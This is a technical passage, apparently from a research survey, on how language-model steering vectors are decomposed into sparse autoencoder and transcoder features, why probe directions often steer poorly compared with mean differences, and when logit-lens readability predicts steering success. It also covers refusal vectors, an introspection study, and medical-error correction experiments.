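
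v = W_dec (f̄₊ − f̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

where bars denote averages over each set. Every input to the encoder is now a natural activation, and amounts can be negative. Encoding h and h + αv for one prompt and subtracting works similarly. It shows which features the vector changes in that context, though a large α may make the steered activation unnatural.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* applied the first version to a refusal vector in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. With an SAE trained on chats, the three largest differences were 1.55, 0.92 and −0.79. The first two features are active at the end of harmful requests, and the third is active at the end of harmless ones. Encoding the vector directly could not have given the third feature a negative value.

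The main weakness of this split is the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance leaves errors about 45% as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. Errors common to both sets of prompts cancel, but v is short, so a small systematic difference between the two sets' errors can make up much of v.

Sparse regression skips the encoder and looks for a few feature directions dᵢ, with coefficients cᵢ of either sign, that make Σ cᵢdᵢ as close as possible to v. One method, matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the direction best aligned with what is left of v and subtracts the part along it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the feature just chosen, and that the sum converges to the closest vector the dictionary can express. This preserves the vector's geometry, but when the dictionary has more features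 than dimensions, many combinations fit about equally well, including some that no natural activation would contain.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that a related method rebuilt a refusal vector in Phi-3 Mini from two features without losing its effect. Subtracting average encodings picked out the same two features. But in Gemma, the researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector. A sparse combination can also include hundreds of features. For the five vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, 48 to 113 features accounted for half of the squared length, and 315 to 595 accounted for 95%.

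Gradient-based attribution preserves the vector's effect on a chosen output instead of its shape. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes some measure L of the output, such as the gap between two logits, and uses the chain rule to split its response to the steering strength s:

∂L/∂s = Σ (∂L/∂A_f)(∂A_f/∂s) + error term

The sum runs over all features f at one layer and over token positions, and A_f is the feature's activity. Each term multiplies how strongly the feature responds to the vector by how strongly the output responds to the feature. For example, a feature whose activity rises by 10 per unit of strength and changes L by 0.01 per unit of activity contributes 0.1. A feature whose activity rises by only 1 but changes L by 0.5 per unit contributes more, 0.5. As Cheng and colleagues did for refusal, the researchers average over strengths from zero to full strength.

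The two factors can lead to very different interpretations of a vector. For one trained vector in the study, the SAE features that responded most were for function words and punctuation, while the logit lens gave "YES".

| Method | What it preserves | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the vector directly | Little, because the bias dominates | Invents features and drops negative amounts |
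| Encode activations, then subtract | Natural inputs and the sign of each change | Two sets of errors |
| Sparse regression with signed coefficients | The vector's direction and length, as far as the dictionary allows | Several combinations may fit |
| Gradient-based attribution | The effect on one chosen output | Says nothing about other outputs |

Another option is to train a new SAE on differences between activations, so that steering vectors resemble its training data. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences between each positive activation and a similar negative one. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, steering with the features they selected introduced more consistent concepts across prompts than steering with the mean difference, though part of the gain came from the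 selection. In one dataset, the mean difference also contained a component that worked against the intended change. Removing it strengthened steering halfway through both models but had little effect three quarters of the way through. A vector can therefore be weak because its components conflict, even if no later layer counteracts it.

### Finding what reads a feature

Once a vector has been split, the weights give a first list of the components that read each part. Let d be a feature's decoder direction and eⱼ the encoder direction of a later feature j. Because the residual stream is a sum, the first feature contributes

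z (d · eⱼ)

to the input of j, where z is its activity. If z is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2, before any rescaling by normalization. For an MLP neuron, eⱼ is replaced by the neuron's input weights, and for a whole steering vector, zd is replaced by αv. To trace a route through an attention head, one first multiplies d by the head's value and output matrices, as for the steering value vectors in the refusal experiments, and then by its attention score.

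The later features usually come from transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP's computation (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Its encoder reads the MLP's input, and its decoder approximates the MLP's output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) separates each contribution into the activity z, which depends on the text, and the dot product, which is fixed by the weights. The dot products can rank later features as possible readers without running the model, but they don't show which of those features are active on a given prompt.

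An attribution graph also accounts for the prompt. Researchers replace each MLP with its transcoder and freeze the attention scores and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. The network between two features is then linear, and the contribution becomes z eⱼ · (Jd), where J is the Jacobian of that frozen network. The graph's nodes are tokens, active features, output logits and the transcoders' errors. To make the graph readable, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the connections that account for 95% of what remains.

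*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these direct contributions are exact but leave out any effect on attention scores. This omission should make little difference for refusal, but a graph would miss most of the effect in the looped transformers, where steering worked through attention patterns.

### Testing which features carry the effect

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* combines these tools with causal tests. The researchers added concept vectors, such as one for "bread", at layer 37 of the 62 layers in Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model reported about 39% of the injections and never reported one when there was none. Resetting a single MLP's output to its unsteered average had the largest effect at layer 45, where it reduced the detection rate to 24.2%.

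Up to 200 transcoder features in later layers, called "gate" features, promote the answer "No". They are most active without steering, and both v and −v suppress them. The direct effect of v can't explain both suppressions, because reversing v reverses the sign of α(v · eⱼ). Earlier features must therefore contribute to the suppression. For example, if x is the amount of steering, two earlier features could have the activities ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a gate with an activity of 4 without steering could subtract both. Its activity would be 4 − |x|, which is 1 at both x = 3 and x = −3.

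The researchers looked for such earlier features by selecting those whose activity rises with steering strength and whose decoder direction has a negative dot product with a gate's encoder direction. They call these features evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to many different vectors. Resetting all the top gate's carriers to their unsteered activity roughly doubled the gate's activity, which confirms that the carriers suppress it.

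To measure each group's share of the effect on 100 concepts, the researchers reset the group's features to their unsteered values during steering. Separately, they copied the group's steered values into an unsteered run.

| Features | Detection rate when reset during steering | Detection rate when copied into an unsteered run |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |
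| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" | Little change | Near 0% |

Resetting the gates removed 74% of the effect, and copying them reproduced 64%. Resetting the carriers removed 64%, and copying them reproduced 27%. These shares overlap because the gates respond to the carriers. The features that promoted "Yes" most strongly made almost no difference (last row), so a ranking by weights and activity needs a causal test.

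*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes similar pitfalls in small models with known features. A decoder direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. In an early version of the study's test, the researchers pushed a reversed feature the wrong way, and a ReLU clipped the result, so they measured an effect of exactly zero.

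Reporting an injection is an unusual behavior, and the interventions on Gemma3-27B covered only the last token of the prompt, so the percentages may not apply to refusal or sentiment. Even in this experiment, several sets of components read the same vector. Resetting the gates lowered the model's success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers supplied the start of a positive answer.

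Examining a vector only at the layer where it is added can also miss how later layers change its effect. *Steering Awareness* studied a Gemma 2 9B model trained to report added vectors. Later layers gradually turned the shift each vector caused toward a direction common to many concepts. When the researchers predicted this shift with a fitted map and added it directly at layer 41, the model reported it. Adding the original vector at the same layer gave a detection score of 0.326, about the same as random noise of equal length (0.309).

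### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature's name usually comes from the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to the feature's effect when added. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two properties separately in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both measures start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20.

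To compute the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked token on the list and multiply its probability by 1 − r/|V|, where r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this product over a run without the amplification.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores are high in the last third, while both tend to be low in between. One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy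 hair.

Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark that combines ratings of how well a response expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions.

| Steering method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
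| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline result is a two- to threefold improvement, but much of that comes from the difference between the first two rows of the table. The filter raised the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over the researchers' own unfiltered run. It also dropped the concepts whose features scored badly, so the filtered averages cover fewer concepts than the other rows.

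The output score favors features that promote particular words. A middle-layer feature for corrigibility might change many later computations without making any characteristic token more likely, and it would score low even if it steered well. The score is therefore better for finding features that strongly affect vocabulary than for ruling out features that work through later layers. A feature's neighbors in the dictionary also affect how well it steers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with close neighbors needed less steering strength to cause refusal, probably because steering along one feature also pushes along its neighbors.

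### Whether the features belong to the model or the dictionary

All of these methods describe a vector in terms of one trained dictionary, and another dictionary may give a different description. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The training text matters too. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, it took more than 32 features from an SAE trained on web text to approximate the refusal vector better than a single feature from an SAE trained on chats.

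The second result suggests training the dictionary on the kind of text in which the vector will be used. It also shows that the number of features in a decomposition depends on more than the vector itself. Agreement between methods is weak reassurance, since the two procedures that found the same pair of features in Phi-3 Mini used the same dictionary.

A decomposition need not be unique to be useful. Two dictionaries could give different lists of features that both predict what happens when a researcher removes part of a vector. The causal tests on Gemma3-27B support the gates in this sense, but they used only one transcoder per layer. Repeating them with transcoders from several training runs would show whether a small group of features always accounts for about the same share of the effect. Lens vectors from averaged Jacobians offer a comparison that doesn't depend on training an SAE.

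The unexplained part is harder to dismiss because an SAE is trained to rebuild activations, so it can leave out a small component that later layers respond to strongly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) addresses this by training features to predict the next layer's features. Attribution graphs and the chain-rule formula keep the error as a separate term, so a researcher can at least measure how much of the effect passes through it. That share can be large. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) describes changes to activations that worked mainly through the part its SAE failed to reconstruct.

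## Why a probe can succeed where steering fails

The sparse autoencoder features that best detect a concept are rarely the ones that best produce it. Similarly, a linear probe may identify a concept in well over 90% of examples, yet adding the probe's direction to the residual stream may hardly change the output.

### Reading along a direction and writing along it

A probe w reads an activation h through the dot product w·h, while steering adds αv to h. A good probe direction separates examples with the concept from examples without it, despite everything else that varies between texts. Fitting the probe doesn't involve the later layers, so w may not be a good steering direction, which has to change something those layers respond to.

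The best linear probe follows from the averages and the spread of the two classes. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. Along w, the class averages lie w·Δμ apart, and the examples within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes this ratio large:

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Substituting w = Σ^(−1/2)u turns the ratio into (u·Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back gives

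w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best probe for separating them is the difference between their means multiplied by the inverse of that covariance.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 9, and the mean difference between the classes is (1, 3). Dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance gives the probe direction, w = (1, 1/3). The cosine between w and the mean difference is 0.6, so they are 53° apart. The second entry differs more between the classes, but the probe gives it less weight because it is also noisier.

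| Direction | Gap between classes, in standard deviations | Positive example scores higher | First entry, per unit step | Second entry, per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, (1, 1/3) | 1.41 | 84% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Mean difference, (1, 3) | 1.10 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

A step along the mean difference changes a later neuron's input three times as much as an equally long step along the probe if the neuron's input comes from the second entry, but only a third as much if it comes from the first. The best steering direction therefore depends on the later layers' weights, which the covariance doesn't describe.

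One reason to still expect the mean difference to work better is that adding it in full moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. A step along the probe that raises the score by the same amount is (1.8, 0.6), which overshoots in the first entry and covers only a fifth of the distance in the second. The resulting activation is therefore not typical of a positive example, even though its score is.

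A probe may even use an entry that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose only the first entry differs between the classes, and the second has the same variance as the first and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The best probe is then (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. But steering along this probe also lowers the unrelated second entry.

### From the probe to the mean difference

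Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives a probe's direction, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows. λ must be above zero when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because Σ then has no inverse. The researchers measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. In the example above, where τ is 5, the direction is 19° from the mean difference at λ = τ and less than 3° from it at λ = 10τ.

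A direction could seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. Directions were therefore compared at strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the average change (KL divergence) in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the gain in log-probability of a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the gain in log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

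In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes were near λ = τ, where a positive example outscored a negative one in 96% to 98% of pairs, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering barely worked. The 60 combinations are not independent tests, since they share three models and two sets of texts.

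For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Geometry explains much of this loss. If only the component along the mean difference changes the behavior, the relative effect is the cosine between the two directions times their relative strength. For example, a cosine of 0.3 and a relative strength of 1.4 give a relative effect of 0.42. This estimate put the best steering directions in the right range in all six combinations. The estimate was too low in Gemma, apparently because the mean difference there has a large component that does little for probing or steering.

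The best direction for steering is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends was 27% to 56% more effective than the mean difference on held-out reviews. However, the probe's input included up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same short prompt, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

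In Gemma, however, matching the texts for truthfulness reduced the effect of the mean difference by two thirds. Even the direction at λ = τ then outperformed it by 30%, and the best directions lay between 3τ and 10τ. In all six matched comparisons, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The study therefore supports moving from the probe toward the mean difference, but it doesn't show that the mean difference itself is best.

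Probes also transferred between models more reliably than mean differences did. The researchers fitted linear maps between two models' activations on neutral text, then used the maps to convert directions from one model to the other. The converted probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and the converted mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The maps may account for some of the lost steering effect, because they fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

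### Predicting success with the logit lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a model's unembedding can predict which concepts a mean difference will steer. The predictor is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. The main test used 24 concept families on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts in each family followed similar templates and had one of two answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia". Billa steered by adding the mean difference between prompts with the two answers, and measured the gain in the target answer's probability.

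Across families, peak lens accuracy and the largest steering effect had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The table shows some of the Gemma-2-2B results.

| Concept family | Peak lens accuracy | Largest gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 41% | 19.8 |
| Solid or liquid | 21% | 14.6 |
| Even or odd | 27% | 0.6 |
| Hot or cold | 11% | 2.4 |
| Heavy or light | 0.6% | 0.4 |

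A plausible explanation for the failure on even and odd numbers is that "odd" ranked below 13,000th when Billa applied the lens to the steering vector itself.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts for which both measures are close to zero. Among families with a peak lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but about 0.5 in the other two. Each model had 9 to 14 such families.

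Billa also trained a small nonlinear network at each layer to recover the answer, and distinguishes three regimes:

- If neither the network nor the lens finds the answer, the concept is absent from the activation and no steering method can work.
- If only the network finds it, the information is present but a mean difference fails. Other methods might succeed.
- If the lens finds it too, a mean difference works.

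The boundary between the first two regimes is uncertain because the network may compute the answer itself. Given an activation that contains "England", it could learn to output "London" even if the model hasn't retrieved that name yet. On geography prompts, the network reached 100% accuracy while the lens peaked at 28%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a control task to detect probes that succeed for the wrong reasons. The control task rejected six apparent successes at naming an object's color, where the probes had exploited how often each color occurred.

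Trained linear probes were a poor guide to the best layer for steering. On five broader families in Gemma-2-2B, they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so small differences in accuracy decided which layer ranked first. For sequences such as the months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 points, compared with 35 points at the best steering layer. The gap was much smaller for arithmetic, where the probe's best layer gave a gain of 11.3 points and the best steering layer gave 13.0.

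Depth is a serious confound when lens accuracy is used to choose a layer. Lens accuracy and steering effect are both near zero in early layers and rise late in the model. Their pooled correlation across layers was 0.78, and their partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. This control assumes that depth has a linear effect, so it cannot fully remove a late jump that both measures share. Always steering at the second-to-last layer also achieved 79% to 100% of the best possible effect in all five families. The comparison between concepts is stronger evidence for the lens, because depth can't easily explain why "Europe" is steerable and "heavy" is not.

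Billa measured each layer's sensitivity to random perturbations by adding random vectors 1% as long as the activation and dividing the change in the logits by the length added. Steering tended to have less effect at more sensitive layers (a correlation of −0.71), which Billa attributes to unstable representations. But early activations are shorter, so normalization alone would make early layers look more sensitive per unit of length. Dividing instead by the added vector's length relative to the activation's would remove this bias.

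The restriction to single-token answers also favors the lens, because the predictor and the outcome concern the same token. Billa's explanation treats the rest of the model as approximately linear and applies the unembedding to the steering vector, so it covers only the direct effect. For refusal, which has no single correct token, Billa replaced lens accuracy with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure correlated closely with steering success (0.945 across the eight layers tested), but it is a kind of probe accuracy, so the correlation doesn't extend the lens result to refusal.

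### Vectors that the unembedding cannot read

A steering vector can work without being readable at the unembedding. For example, Llama's refusal vector works from a middle layer, although the lens gives no clear refusal words for it.

Nadaf found similar cases with function vectors, which are mean differences between activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or plurals, in six models. Nadaf counted a task as steerable in a model if steering gave an accuracy above 10%, and as readable if the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not readable, and only 3 were readable but not steerable. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable at layers 28 to 32.

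Nadaf's results conflict with Billa's less than they seem to. Nadaf applied the lens to unsteered prompts without examples, which may not indicate which task the model should perform. The vector specifies the task, and later layers can then compute the answer. Billa's vectors represent particular answers, so they depend less on later computation.

A criterion that covers both kinds of vector has to account for how the later layers transform the vector. Ignoring normalization, the lens measures w·v, where w is now a token's row in the unembedding. Including the later layers through the Jacobian J, taken from the steering layer to the last layer, gives w·(Jv). The two measures agree near the output, but in the middle of a model w·v can be zero while w·(Jv) is large.

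Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, provide evidence for this kind of criterion. In four models and for 50 concepts, they write the first-order change in the total probability of a concept's words as a product of three factors:

- Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes the vector causes, with each token weighted by its current probability.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.03 when P is 0.1% and 0.5 when P is 50%.
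- Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership in the set of concept words.

Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probes of the same length. Probes trained using only high-capacity directions steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection accuracy. Ordinary probes evidently fail at steering in part because they point in directions to which the rest of the model responds weakly.

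Alignment varied with context, so the same vector could promote a concept on one prompt and suppress it on another. The factors also describe small changes and count only words that express the concept, so they are less suitable for a behavior like refusal.

Alignment with what later layers read resolves the main conflict, since it is consistent with both refusal vectors and late vectors that act directly on the output. It doesn't fully explain why Billa's vector from "London" to "Paris" had no effect in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Perhaps the last token's activation doesn't yet contain the answer at that depth, because later heads still have to retrieve it from an earlier token such as "England". Computing both w·v and w·(Jv) for the same vectors in middle layers would show which predicts steering better.

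### Medical errors that fixed vectors did not correct

Steering can fail even when later layers clearly respond to the vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers medical exam questions. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if it follows long reasoning and at least six of ten sampled answers to the same question were correct.

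A probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the larger group. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 test questions, including mean differences, probe directions, several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors specific to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4), and a vector for what all the error types had in common lowered it by 12.1 points. The vectors did affect the model's output, since steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three settings Liu examined in detail.

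For the erasure test, Liu removed the component of the activation along the overthinking direction d (scaled to length 1) at layer 16:

h ← h − (d·h)d

Removing this direction with a simple projection lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, with 177 answers becoming wrong and 131 becoming right. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The paper's abstract names a more elaborate erasure method, LEACE, but according to a footnote, the experiment used the simple projection. A variant that partly corrected for the covariance lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

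Liu's explanation is entanglement, meaning that the error signal shares its direction with computation the model needs for the task. Pushing along that direction to correct the reasoning therefore disrupts it. Liu accepts that the results are equally consistent with the direction itself being a necessary part of correct reasoning.

The evidence for entanglement has some gaps. Removing a random direction is a weak control, because an activation with thousands of entries has only a tiny component along it. A fairer control would remove directions with components as large as that of the direction being tested. Liu also reports that 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lies along a direction shared by all the error types, compared with 0.1% for a refusal vector. But this shared direction is the average of the error vectors, so the overlap shows that the vectors are similar without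 showing that the model uses the direction for useful computation.

The probe may also be detecting a consequence of the error. Its balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) was 62.3% at the end of the response but only 54.4% at the end of the prompt. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, and changing that signal won't necessarily change whatever caused the mistake. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also found that correctness generally becomes easier to decode as a reasoning trace proceeds.

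Correcting answers is also harder with a fixed vector than triggering refusals, because each question needs a different correction. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer 18% to 44% of the questions they had previously answered incorrectly and inconsistently. The steering corrected few wrong answers, about as many as a random vector did.

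Still, a fixed vector can improve reasoning, as Sinii and colleagues showed with vectors trained on mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train those vectors for their effect on the final answer, whereas Liu derived vectors from differences between activations or from probes. The medical result may therefore reflect the choice of direction as much as any limit on fixed vectors. Liu did gain 2.8 points with a small nonlinear network that adjusted each activation separately. This suggests that editing the activations at that layer can help, though it is one result with a p-value of 0.025.

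### Telling the causes apart

Some checks on a steering vector need only the training activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the mean difference, and when the differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. These checks are more relevant than a probe's accuracy because they test the direction that will be added. They don't measure its effect on later layers, though, and finding the cause of a failure requires interventions.

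| Cause of failure | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The information correlates with the behavior, but the model doesn't use it | Remove the concept along every direction from which a probe can decode it | The behavior doesn't change |
| The vector points in the wrong direction | Swap whole activations between examples with and without the concept, then try other vectors at the same layer and with the same side effect | The swap changes the behavior, and another vector works |
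| No later layer reads the vector | Compare each later layer's output with and without the vector | The outputs hardly change |
| Later layers absorb the vector | Hold the MLPs or the opposing components at their unsteered outputs | Steering gets stronger |
| The vector shares directions with other computations | Remove the components of the vector that other tasks depend on | The intended effect remains, and the other tasks suffer less |

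The causes can occur together, and some results are ambiguous. Removing every decodable direction may also remove unrelated information, so the result is clearest when the removal changes nothing. In the medical study, the large share of changed answers is evidence against a missing reader or complete absorption. The other three causes remain possible, because Liu erased only one direction at a time and did not test a vector trained directly on the correctness of the final answer.
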